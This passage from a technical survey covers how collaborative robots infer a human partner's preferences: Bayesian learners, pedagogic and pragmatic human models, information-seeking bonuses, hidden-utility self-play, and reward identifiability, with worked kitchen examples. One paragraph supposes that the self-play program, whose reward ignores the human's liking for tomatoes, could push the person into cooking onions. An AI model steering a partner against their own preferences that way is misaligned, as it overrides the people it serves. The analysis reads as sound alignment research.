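P(a_H | s, θ_H) = exp(β r_bc(s, a_H; θ_H)) / Σ exp(β r_bc(s, a′; θ_H))

with β = 0.5 and the sum running over every action a′ that the human could have taken.

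After seeing the human act, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the human takes the glass, the belief in "prefers glass" rises to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.38), or 0.72. If the human takes the plate, the belief in "prefers plate" rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.03), or 0.955.

A learner that ignored its own reward would compare only 5 with 1 and reach 0.88 in both cases. The difference arises because the glass is awkward for this robot, so a human may take it to spare the robot. A human who prefers plates gives up 4 points by taking the glass, but the robot gains 3, so the team loses only 1. Such a human takes the glass 38% of the time, compared with 12% for a human who ignored the robot. Taking the glass is therefore weak evidence that the human prefers glasses. Taking the plate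 is strong evidence that the human prefers plates, because a human who prefers glasses and considers the robot's reward would rarely leave the glass to the robot.

The robot repeats the update at every step. Two glasses in a row raise the belief in "prefers glass" to 0.87, and three raise it to 0.94. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the human follows a fixed policy. A human who teaches breaks this assumption by reacting to what the robot seems to believe. Although an ICPL game is a CIRL game, the Bayesian Learner, like ordinary IRL, assumes a particular kind of human and responds to that human instead of looking for the optimal pair of policies.

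An implementation of the update should include the denominator. If the robot compared the hypotheses by exp(β r_bc) alone, a glass would give 12 against 8 and a plate 9 against 5. The difference is 4 either way, so the belief would be 0.88 in both cases. The robot's own reward would cancel because it is the same under every hypothesis. It affects the inference only through the denominator, which includes the option that the human passed up.

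The version that Zhao and colleagues ran also loses this effect. It replaces the best-case reward with a fixed score, 0.9 if the action is the best one under the hypothesis and 0.1 otherwise, and rescales over hypotheses instead of actions. In the example, with the same β, the belief would rise to about 0.60 whichever item the human took. Zhao and colleagues explain the fixed score with a case in which the chosen action is worth 3 under two hypotheses, while the alternative is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 2 under the other. A human who always maximizes reward would choose the same action under both, so the choice should not favor either. This is right for someone who never makes mistakes, but people who do make mistakes make more of them when the options are close in value, and the fixed score does not account for this.

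### Planning on the expected reward

To choose its own action, the robot predicts, for each option, how likely the human is to take each possible action under each hypothesis, and averages the value of the outcomes over its belief. That value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Suppose the next load again has one glass and one plate, and the human will take whatever the robot leaves. Let b be the robot's probability that the human prefers glass. If the robot takes the plate, the expected total is 3 + 4 + (1 + 4b), or 8 + 4b. If it takes the glass, the expected total is 9 − 4b. The robot should take the plate whenever b is above 1/8. It does so both at first and after seeing the human take a glass. If it has seen the human take the plate, b is 0.045, so it takes the awkward glass itself.

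The learner that ignored its own reward would make the same choices with this robot, though only just (its b after a plate is 0.12). But this robot's individual reward distorts that learner's estimate of the human, which leads to a worse choice when a new robot arrives for which the glass is worth 4 and the plate 1. The new robot should leave the glass to the human only if b is above 7/8. After one observed glass, the Bayesian Learner's b is 0.72, so the new robot takes the glass, for an expected total of 9.1. The other learner's b is 0.88, just high enough to make the new robot take the plate, for an expected total of only 7.9 when calculated with the more accurate b of 0.72.

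All of this assumes that the human cares about the common composite. A human who follows their own composite, or who does not know that glasses are difficult for the robot, will behave as the simpler learner predicts. The correct belief is then 0.88, and the Bayesian Learner infers too little from the choice of a glass and too much from the choice of a plate. *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) includes work on robots that tell their partners what they can do, which would at least help humans who do not know about the robot's difficulty.

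The planning step makes a large simplification by holding the belief fixed while it looks ahead, as if the robot would learn nothing more. That was correct in the paperclip game, where the robot moved last, but the Bayesian Learner plans this way from the first step, when nearly all the evidence is still to come. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the opposite simplification. Its robot plans as if it will know the human's goal for certain after one step, so that the two players can then act as a single agent. This is exact in the games the paper covers, where one human action does reveal the goal. Under either simplification, the robot has no reason to choose an action for the information it would provide.

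### Seeking informative states

Zhao and colleagues use another dishwasher example to show what such a robot misses. Three bowls and one cup are left, and the robot reaches in first. Each item earns a task reward of 1. The robot's individual reward is 7 for the cup and 4 for a bowl. The human's is 10 for one kind of item and 4 for the other, but the robot does not know which.

The human's expected reward, averaged over the two hypotheses, is 7 for any object, so the Bayesian Learner chooses based on its own reward and takes the cup. This leaves the human only bowls to choose from, so the robot learns nothing about the human's preference. If the robot takes a bowl first, the human can choose between a bowl and the cup, and that choice reveals the preference. If the human prefers cups, the team then scores 26 points instead of 23 (the totals printed with the example are each one point lower).

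Their second algorithm, the *Bayesian Information Seeking Learner*, adds a bonus for moves that lead to such choices. It measures uncertainty by the *entropy* of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ_H) log b(θ_H)

which is 0 when the robot is certain and largest when all hypotheses are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, an even belief over two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit. The bonus for a robot action is

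I(a_R) = H(b) − E[ the lowest entropy that any human action in the next state could leave ]

where the average E is over what the human may do in the current step and over the next states that may follow. The bonus concerns the next state because the players act simultaneously, so the robot's move can only affect the human's later choices. The robot adds I to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

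The measure is optimistic because it counts only the most informative action the human could take. In the glass-and-plate example, 0.86 bits of uncertainty would remain if the human took a glass, and 0.26 if they took a plate. The formula therefore uses the plate's gain of 0.74 bits. But the human takes the plate only a third of the time, so the average gain is 0.34 bits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the human will not always take the most informative action, and say that the robot is only looking for states that make such an action possible.

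The bonus also mixes units by adding bits to reward points at a fixed rate, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the robot much less curious in the same task. A CIRL game needs no such conversion, because information is worth whatever it adds to later rewards. In the example with the bowls and the cup, if the human prefers bowls, the team earns 35 points whichever object the robot takes first, because the human leaves the cup and the robot can take it on the next turn. Taking a bowl first therefore averages 30.5 points, compared with 29 for taking the cup first. A robot that planned to the end of the task under each hypothesis would choose a bowl without any bonus. Such planning requires a lot of computation in larger games, and the bonus is a substitute that requires less because it looks only one state ahead. In their main simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that the bonus brought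 no significant improvement over the plain Bayesian Learner.

The algorithm also includes a switch, α, to stop the robot from seeking information it cannot use. When several hypotheses predict the same human action, it does not matter which of them is true, so the switch is supposed to turn the bonus off when the leading hypotheses agree. However, the formula given for α counts the actions on which the hypotheses agree, which would have the opposite effect, so anyone reusing the algorithm should follow the description instead.

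### Preferences about what the robot does

Without the loophole described above, the human's reward can represent distrust of the robot only as a bonus for handling the glasses oneself. With one glass, one plate and two agents, this does no harm. One of the agents must take the glass, so a penalty of 4 when the robot handles it has the same effect on the choice as a bonus of 4 when the human does. The penalty and the bonus can have different effects once the glass can stay in the machine, a third agent could take it, or the human minds how the robot holds it. The bonus would then give the human a reason to handle glasses but no reason to object to the robot handling them carelessly.

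People express preferences about the robot's share of a task when given the chance. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants built figures with a robot and could tell it what to do. Some requests divided the work, as in "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". Others mentioned only the robot's part, such as the top of a tree. All but two participants preferred being able to instruct the robot over having the system assign the activities, citing reasons such as a greater sense of control.

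Nikolaidis and colleagues learn such preferences by having the human and robot swap roles. The two first practice the task in a virtual environment in their normal roles, and the robot learns how the human acts. Then they switch, and the human demonstrates what the robot should do. This gives the robot direct evidence about its own part of the job, but it requires training sessions that the Bayesian Learner does not need. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also uses a hidden preference reward that scores the robot's actions, such as which shelf it puts a plate on. The robot learns this reward by asking questions.

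Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, change the reward itself. They start from the formulation of Zhao and colleagues, drop the robot's individual reward, and let the human's preferences cover both agents:

R_pref = w · (φ_R(s, a_R) + φ_H(s, a_H))

φ_R and φ_H list features of what the robot and the human do, and w holds the human's weights, which the robot has to learn. Because the same weights apply to both agents, what the human does shows what the robot should do. In the experiment, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who puts them on a pizza. Someone who always adds the cheese before the sauce would presumably like the robot to pass the cheese first. The person can also press a button to approve or reject the robot's last move.

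In simulation, learning from both actions and buttons gave an average error of 0.15 in the learned weights, compared with about 0.25 for either source alone. With 21 real participants, the errors were much larger: 0.85 for both together, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for buttons alone. The overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When the robot acted on the weights it had learned, it deviated from the participant's preferences in 33% of its moves after learning from actions alone and in 36% after learning from both. With real participants, learning from actions alone therefore worked about as well as learning from buttons or from both.

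Sharing the weights works because the roles are fixed, so nobody has to decide who takes the cheese. Candon and colleagues also assume that the person wants the same things from both agents. This assumption fails for someone who wants to handle the glasses and keep the robot away from them. The designer would have to know this preference beforehand and give the feature opposite signs for the human and the robot.

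### Adding the rewards

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) argues against weighting human and robot effort equally, as a plain sum does, because human time and attention are more valuable. It multiplies human effort by a factor before comparing it with the robot's. The paper uses this factor to decide who should do what, but it would also affect what the robot infers about the human's preferences. If the human's reward counted double in the glass-and-plate example, a human who prefers plates would rarely give one up to spare the robot. Seeing the human take the glass would then raise the belief in "prefers glass" to 0.93 instead of 0.72. A robot can therefore misjudge its partner's preferences if it is wrong about how much weight the partner gives to the robot's reward.

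When robot cost and human preferences are summed, a large enough cost can also outweigh any preference. The same paper treats explicit requests as constraints on the plan, so a person who asks to do a certain step is assigned it even if another plan would lower the robot's cost. A constraint suits a firm request better than a mild preference, which the person might willingly give up to finish the job faster.

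Some facts about a partner, such as what they are unable to do, do not belong in a reward. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, point out that a partner who always leaves the bulky object to the robot may be following a strategy, or may be unable to lift it. An ICPL robot can record this inability only as a very low reward for lifting. If the task reward were large enough, it would still plan for the human to lift the object. Tisnikar and colleagues' robot instead knows the reward and has to infer a list of yes-or-no capabilities. If the partner lacks a capability that an action requires, the action leaves the state unchanged. The robot guesses a list, simulates how the task would have gone, and compares the result with what happened.

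They argue that capabilities carry over from one task to the next, but most learned preferences apply only to the task in which the robot learned them. This weakens the case for learning the human's reward separately. An estimate of the human's preferences may still hold with a different robot, but a preference about glasses is little help in deciding who should carry the shopping. The same problem applies to the robot's side, and Zhao and colleagues mention deadlines and likely errors as constraints that a reward may not capture.

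### A given list of hypotheses

The Bayesian Learner can only choose among the hypotheses on its list. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the list contained every ordering of the true reward values (24 orderings for four actions), so it always included the right one. The robot started with the exact strengths of the human's likes and dislikes, which is more information than a robot in a real kitchen would have, and had to learn only which action each value belonged to.

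Suppose the human in the glass-and-plate example is indifferent, with a reward of 3 for either item, and takes the glass 82% of the time only to spare the robot from handling it. The robot considers only two hypotheses, "prefers glass" and "prefers plate", which predict that the human takes the glass 97% and 38% of the time, respectively. On average, each observation slightly favors "prefers glass", so after enough loads the robot becomes almost certain of a preference the human doesn't have. With the first robot, this error wouldn't lower the team's reward, since that robot should take the plate anyway. But the new robot, which is good with glasses, would leave them all to the human, and the team would earn 7 points per load instead of 10.

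A longer list helps, but it soon becomes unmanageable. Ten reward values have over 3.6 million orderings, and the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has far too many possible goals to list. Candon and colleagues avoid the list by sampling random weights and gradually adjusting each sample to make the observed behavior as likely as possible. Their robot can therefore learn an intermediate preference that nobody listed beforehand. A designer must still choose the features, six for the order of the ingredients and two for how crowded the workspace may get, and the robot cannot learn preferences about anything else.

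## Assumptions about how the partner chooses actions

A human who takes a glass may like glasses or may only be sparing the robot from having to take it. To judge which, a learner needs a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each action under each possible reward. The Boltzmann formula provides part of this model by turning values into probabilities, but the designer still has to decide which values the human compares.

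### Four human models

The *literal human* acts as if alone and considers only each action's direct value to them. The *optimistic human*, which the Bayesian Learner assumes, expects the robot to make the best complementary move. The *averaging human* treats all the robot's actions as equally likely and compares the average results. The *pedagogic human* also considers what the robot will conclude from an action and how that will change its later choices.

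The glass-and-plate example shows how much the choice of model matters. As before, β is 0.5, splitting the work earns 3, the robot gets 1 for the glass and 4 for the plate, and the human gets 5 for one item and 1 for the other. Suppose also that if both reach for the plate, the team earns nothing, and if both reach for the glass, it breaks and the team loses 6. The situation is slightly different for the pedagogic human in the table, who knows that the robot is waiting to take whichever item is left and that a second load will follow.

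| Human model | Takes the glass if they prefer glass | Takes the glass if they prefer plates | Belief in "prefers glass" after a glass | Belief in "prefers glass" after a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 88% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Optimistic | 97% | 38% | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| Averaging | 56% | 15% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Pedagogic | 99.9% | 27% | 0.79 | 0.001 |

The averaging human often avoids the glass for fear of breaking it, so taking the plate is only weak evidence of what they like. After seeing the human take a plate, a robot that assumed an averaging human would keep taking plates, since 0.34 is above the threshold of 1/8 found earlier. A robot that assumed any of the other three models would switch to the awkward glass.

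### The pragmatic-pedagogic recursion

A robot that expects a pedagogic human is called *pragmatic*, a term borrowed from the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Planning for such a robot is circular, because the best lesson depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which lessons the human would give. For their optimal policy pair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity by assuming that both players are rational and coordinate before the game. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) allow for human mistakes and look for lessons and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

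Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the team can expect from state s, given the robot's belief b, the two actions and the human's true reward parameter θ. Four rules then define the solution:

1. The human chooses a_H with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).
2. The robot multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability that rule 1 gives to the observed action, and rescales. This produces the new belief b′.
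3. The robot chooses the action with the highest Q, averaged over its belief and the human's likely replies.
4. Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q of the next step, which starts from the new state and the new belief b′.

Rule 1 depends on Q, Q depends on b′, and b′ depends on rule 1. The computation therefore starts at the last step, where Q is just the immediate reward, and works backward. At each earlier step it searches for a *fixed point*, a set of choice probabilities and beliefs where the probabilities produce the beliefs and the beliefs produce the same probabilities.

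The pedagogic row of the table comes from such a calculation, without discounting. In the second load, the robot picks first and the human takes what is left. The calculation starts from the optimistic row, where the robot's belief is 0.72 after a glass and 0.045 after a plate. With these beliefs, the robot takes the plate from the second load if the human took the glass from the first, and the glass if the human took the plate. A human who prefers plates compares 8 + 8 = 16 for taking the glass now with 9 + 9 = 18 for taking the plate. The gap has grown from 1 to 2, so the chance of taking the glass drops from 38% to 27%. A human who prefers glass compares 24 with 10 and almost never takes the plate. A robot that expects this behavior reaches beliefs of 0.79 after a glass and 0.001 after a plate. These lead to the same choices in the second load, so the calculation has reached a fixed point.

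The recursion assumes that the human can work out the robot's belief, at least roughly, and sees which action the robot has begun before choosing their own. The second assumption suits a slow robot arm, but it fails when both players move at once. The recursion may also have several fixed points, just as the paperclip game has both a natural and a reversed code. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on the more obvious convention, but their method cannot predict which one that is.

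They tested the recursion in a simulated kitchen where a human wants one of several recipes and cannot tell the robot which. In one case the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. The human waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that the goal is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot, which assumes a literal human, sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

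With four recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Human's rationality | Literal robot and literal human | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Each robot in this table is paired with a human who behaves as the robot assumes. The figures show the gain when both the human and the robot change their behavior. They don't measure how a pragmatic robot performs with a human who isn't teaching.

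*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a general formula for the problem in its block-building example, where even a perfectly rational human could not get through to a literal robot. Suppose the robot is choosing between two goals and gives the true one a prior probability of b. The human takes one of k equally good actions for the true goal, and the same action is also one of m equally good actions for the other goal. The literal robot's belief in the true goal then cannot rise above

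m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing. With the blocks, k is 1 and m is 2, so a belief that starts below one third stays below one half. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because a rational human might take this action for either goal.

### Simulated partners

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the human model matters when the task, the robot and the human each have their own reward. In their simulation, a human and a robot clear away one heavy and fragile object, one heavy and sturdy object, and one light and fragile object. The heavy objects move only if both choose them at the same time. The team gains 2 points for each object and loses 1 for each step. The human's individual rewards are random numbers between 1 and 10, and the robot's are the same numbers in a random order. Each pair played six rounds, and the experiment covered 100 random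 sets of rewards. The score was the team's composite reward in the last round as a share of the best possible.

They compared the Bayesian Learner, its information-seeking version, a pragmatic robot based on the recursion of Fisac and colleagues, and *maximum-entropy IRL*, a standard method that fits one reward function to everything both players have done, without separating the three parts. The simulated partners were optimistic, averaging or pedagogic, and either perfectly rational (β = ∞) or noisy (β = 1).

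The robots performed best when their assumptions about the human were correct. With perfectly rational partners, both Bayesian learners played optimally in the later rounds if the human was optimistic, and the pragmatic robot performed best if the human was pedagogic. The pattern was the same with noisy partners. The information-seeking version gave up some reward early on, sometimes by doing nothing for a turn, and its bonus brought no significant gain.

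The averaging human was meant as a neutral test because none of the robots assumes it. Both Bayesian learners beat the pragmatic robot here too, and with a rational human they again played optimally. The test is not quite neutral, though, because the averaging human, like the optimistic one, ignores what the robot believes. In the glass-and-plate example, if collisions carried no penalty, averaging would halve every value, so a perfectly rational averaging human would choose as the optimistic one does. The pragmatic robot was also at a disadvantage because the recursion assumes that the human sees the robot's action first, but the players moved simultaneously.

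In a second game, one player has to lure an enemy spaceship while the other shoots it. Once one player is in position as bait, the other can no longer take that role, so a robot that rushes into its favorite role prevents the human from revealing a preference. The information-seeking robot can instead wait a turn and watch. With rational partners, it reliably beat the plain Bayesian Learner over 20 random sets of rewards. The pragmatic robot did about as well as the information-seeking one with optimistic and averaging partners, and better with pedagogic ones. Its wrong model of the human therefore did not make it do worse than the information-seeking robot in this game, although it had in the first.

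### A pilot with five people

Zhao and colleagues also had five people clear objects in an online game, once with each of the four robots. In the third and last round, the teams earned these average shares of the best possible reward:

| Robot | Share of the optimal reward |
|---|---|
| Information-seeking Bayesian Learner | 86% |
| Plain Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 62% |
| Pragmatic robot | 48% |

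The participants also rated the collaboration as more fluent with the two Bayesian learners. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the optimistic model may be closer to how people reason in this task than the pedagogic one. They ran no significance tests because the sample was small.

With five people, even a unanimous result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard, because if two robots were equally good, all five participants would still do better with the same one about 6% of the time, above the conventional limit of 5%. A single participant who scored 30% instead of 100% would also account for the whole 14-point gap between the two Bayesian learners, which the main simulations give no reason to expect. And since each person played with all four robots, practice may have helped whichever robots came later, an effect that five people cannot balance evenly across four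 robots.

The pilot shows that people can play the game and that the Bayesian learners can work with human partners. The pragmatic robot's low score is a reason to run a larger study, but it could have come from chance, the simultaneous moves or an incorrect model of the human.

### People who try to teach

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves in three steps that a literal robot is the safer choice. First, a teaching human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to teaching. Second, with a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal human, because teaching is by definition an improvement on acting literally. Third, a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A pragmatic robot with a literal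 human therefore does no better than any of the other three pairings.

The paper then tested the robots on recorded demonstrations from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or subtracted 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration, and also earned money for the learner's points. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop repeatedly over safe tiles.

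The literal robot guessed the reward slightly more often than the pragmatic robot even from the teachers' demonstrations, where the theory predicts that the pragmatic robot should do better. The difference was not significant. One reason for this result is that some people who were asked to teach did not behave like the pedagogic model, which described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The literal robot still did no better than the pragmatic one in this simulation, so people must also differ from the pedagogic model in ways that the paper did not identify.

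A half-and-half mixture of the two human models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, but it did not help the robot infer the reward. The paper explains that a model can predict actions better but be less useful for inferring their causes. Its numerical example can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose that people who prefer glasses take a glass twice and a bowl once, while people who prefer plates take a bowl twice and a plate four times. Model A correctly predicts that plate-lovers take a bowl one third of the time, while Model B wrongly predicts two thirds.

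Only the bowls are ambiguous. If the robot starts with an even belief, seeing a bowl does not change that belief under model A, but under model B it raises the belief in "prefers plates" to two thirds. Two of the three bowls did come from plate-lovers, so model B gives the correct preferences a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (The product printed in the paper has one factor too many, which would reverse the comparison.) However, model B does better only because its error offsets the error in the even starting belief. Two thirds of the observations come from plate-lovers, so the robot should have started at two thirds. With that starting belief, model A reaches 0.148 and model B drops to 0.128. On average, an exact human model with an exact prior cannot do worse in this way, but a robot with real partners has neither an exact model nor an exact prior.

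In a kitchen, a person can notice that the robot has misunderstood and try again, but these experiments leave that out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But people can use that control only if they have some idea of how the robot will interpret their next move.

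### Mistakes about rationality and trust

A robot can choose the right kind of human model and still be wrong about β. Suppose the optimistic human in the glass-and-plate example has a β of 0.5. After the human takes one glass, the robot's belief in "prefers glass" should be 0.72. A robot that assumes a β of 5 reaches 0.99, although a human who prefers plates would take the glass 38% of the time. Overestimating β can therefore make the robot almost certain of something false. Underestimating β makes learning slow. A robot that assumes a β of 0.05 reaches only 0.55 after the same observation.

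Candon and colleagues found this pattern in their pizza simulations. A wrong β for the human's actions significantly increased the error in the learned preferences, especially when the robot assumed that a noisy human (β = 1) was much more rational (β = 10). A wrong β for the approval buttons mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12. But in the simulations of Zhao and colleagues, the human's true β made no difference to the team's performance. Their learner uses the fixed score described earlier, which ignores how close the alternatives are. They also measured the team's reward, which can stay the same even when the estimate of the human's preferences gets worse.

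Candon and colleagues estimated each real participant's β from a practice pizza. The errors were still much larger than in simulation, though the real participants also made only three pizzas each instead of ten. Learning from buttons alone, the robot would have gone against the participant's preferences in 47% of its moves, even though its features covered every preference on the list participants chose from. The experimenter had also gone through examples to make sure participants understood the preference they chose. Candon and colleagues suggest learning each person's β together with their preferences.

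People may also do something because the robot suggested it. Bhat and colleagues include this in their human model for the search task, in which an agent recommends whether to send an armored robot in first. The person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose someone who cares mainly about health would send the robot in 90% of the time when deciding alone, and someone who cares mainly about time would do so 30% of the time. At a trust level of 0.8, the first person follows a recommendation to send it in 98% of the time and the second 86% of the time. An initial probability of 0.5 that the person cares mainly about health therefore rises only to 0.53 when they comply, whereas it would rise to 0.75 if trust were ignored. A refusal lowers it to 0.125 at any level of trust below 1, because only people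 who are deciding for themselves refuse. An agent that people trusted completely would learn nothing from their choices, even if its recommendations were good, because they would always comply.

### Training with invented preferences

The learners above rely on a model of human behavior that someone wrote in advance. Another approach is to train a program to adapt to new partners. Programs that learn by playing together, a method called *self-play*, often develop habits that new partners do not share, so researchers first train a varied pool of artificial partners and then train the final program with them. But the partners in the pool normally all pursue the game's official reward.

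*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup. In one kitchen the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more. Every partner in a conventional training pool learned to cook only onion soup. When a human brought tomatoes, the program trained with that pool added onions to the same pot and spoiled the order.

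*Hidden-Utility Self-Play* trains a program with partners that have invented preferences. In the underlying game, the partner maximizes a hidden reward that only it can see, while the program maximizes the task reward. According to a lemma, any human policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state of the game is part of a Nash equilibrium for some hidden reward.

The lemma does not show that training will find humanlike partners. A hidden reward of zero everywhere already satisfies it, because the partner then has no reason to change its policy, whichever one it has, and the program can play its best reply. The lemma also does not cover pedagogic humans, whose actions depend on the robot's beliefs. Whether the method works depends on which hidden rewards the designers choose.

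Yu and colleagues build these rewards from events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each event a random weight. They train a partner for each set of weights and discard partners whose behavior is too similar. Half of the final pool of 36 are conventional partners. The program then plays with random members of this pool and learns to adjust to each.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play showed the largest gain with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. In the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, it scored 278 points with this partner, while three conventional methods scored between 16 and 23. With partners trained to imitate recorded human players, the new method was only slightly better or about the same.

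Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with the four programs and ranked them by helpfulness, placing Hidden-Utility Self-Play clearly first. When they then tried to score as high as possible, the programs did about equally well in the two simplest kitchens. In the kitchen with the most varied orders, teams with Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, partly because it used the middle pot much more. In the distant-tomato kitchen, it was the only program that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes, and it scored almost as well as the best alternative when the human preferred onions (340 points compared with 344).

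This program maximizes its own reward rather than a composite reward shared with the human. Its reward gives no value to the human's liking for tomatoes, and it helps with tomato soup only because that is how to score with someone who insists on tomatoes. If it could easily get the human to give up and cook onions, nothing in its reward would discourage it from doing so. The free-play rankings are encouraging because people felt helped by a program whose reward did not directly include their preferences. The method also requires the designer to list the relevant events, much as the Bayesian Learner requires a list of hypotheses.

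### What people want from a partner

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people's preferences among partners had little to do with the score. In this online study, 287 people played a game with a program, catching moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each participant played with two of five programs and chose a favorite, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15. The *Ignorant* program planned the best route for itself and ignored what the human was doing. The *Omit* program did the same but skipped any target the human was already heading for. The other three were variants of Omit: *Divide* stayed in the half of the field away from the human, *Delay* paused before choosing each new target, and *Bottom-Feeder* went for the low-value targets.

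The Ignorant program scored the most points itself, but participants chose it in only 20% of its comparisons with few targets and 23% with many. They most often preferred Bottom-Feeder with few targets (67%) and Divide with many (68%). Omit came second both times, with 65% and 62%. Its team score was slightly lower than the Ignorant program's with few targets, and slightly but not significantly higher with many.

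People preferred programs whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the program more than getting ahead of it. Neither the human's score nor the program's predicted which partner they chose. When there were few targets, people also avoided programs that took targets they were already chasing. The individual reward of Zhao and colleagues leaves out these preferences about the robot's conduct. Even a robot with a perfect model of how people choose targets could be an unpopular partner if it used that model only to raise the team's score.

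Omit doesn't need to estimate β or the human's preferences, because the human's click shows which target to avoid. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* applies a similar rule to a real robot. A camera tracks which object the person is handling, and the robot temporarily avoids every activity that could interfere. Such a robot avoids many of the errors described above, but it doesn't learn the person's preferences in one job for use in the next.

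Mayer and colleagues could predict 62% of the choices from scores, stolen targets and other measurements of play, and more than 80% from the participants' answers to questions such as whether the program had felt like a teammate. A robot can record measurements of play while it works, but it would have to ask people the questions, and people who have just decided which partner they like may give answers that fit that decision.

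## Separating task reward from individual reward in observed behaviour

Most of the robots described so far know the task reward and have to work out only what their partner prefers. An observer who knows neither part faces an obstacle that no amount of watching removes. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each unload the dishwasher alone, on different days, and that each maximizes the task reward plus their own individual reward. Take any function f of the state and action, add it to the task reward, and subtract it from all three individual rewards:

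(R_task + f) + (R_i − f) = R_task + R_i

Each person's total stays the same, and so does everything they do. In this example, they can carry the glasses one at a time or two at once:

| | One at a time | Two at once |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for Ann, Ben and Cara | 12, 12, 11 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Explanation A: task reward | 9 | 10 |
| Explanation A: individual rewards | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Explanation B: task reward | 12 | 10 |
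| Explanation B: individual rewards | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under explanation A, the job goes slightly better when people carry two glasses at once, but all three people are afraid of breaking one. Under explanation B, carrying one glass at a time is part of doing the job well, and Cara finds it a little tedious. B is A with f set to 3 for carrying one glass and 0 for carrying two. More extreme choices of f also fit, such as f = −R_task, where the task reward is zero and all three people happen to enjoy doing the job.

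### When the split matters

Both explanations predict the same choices from Ann tomorrow, so an observer who only wants to predict how these people will act in this job needs only each person's total reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the task never changes, a robot can copy the first demonstration without needing another.

The split matters when designers use one part without the other. If a robot that never drops anything takes over the job and its designers give it the learned task reward, it will carry two glasses at once under A and one under B. If Ann moves on to unpacking groceries, the designers might write the reward for that task by hand and add her individual reward to predict what she will do. Under A, but not B, her individual reward includes a preference for carrying one thing at a time.

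The observer can still predict some new combinations of person and task. If the observer has also watched Ben unpack groceries, Ann's total for groceries is Ben's total for groceries plus the difference between Ann's and Ben's totals for the dishwasher. Any f cancels out of this sum. An observer who has watched many people do many tasks can therefore predict how any of them would do any of the tasks, but still can't tell which part of the reward comes from the task.

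Restricting what each part can depend on also leaves fewer choices of f. Zhao and colleagues define an individual reward as depending on the state and the agent's own action. If two people each maximize their own composite, both individual rewards have to offset f, so f can depend only on the state. The common composite allows more choices of f, because any term that depends on the human's action can move directly from the human's reward to the task reward. For example, the 2 points that the human got for taking the cutlery could equally be 2 points that the team gets whenever the human takes it.

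### Many tasks with known rewards

If the observer knows the task reward, there is nowhere to put f. Amin and colleagues study a learner in this position. In each task, the human maximizes

Y = θ + R

where R is the known reward for that task and θ is the human's own reward, which stays the same from task to task. Their example is a self-driving car. It is easy to reward a car for completing a parallel park, but a car with only that reward may box in its neighbors. Courtesy belongs to θ, which applies to parking and to every other maneuver.

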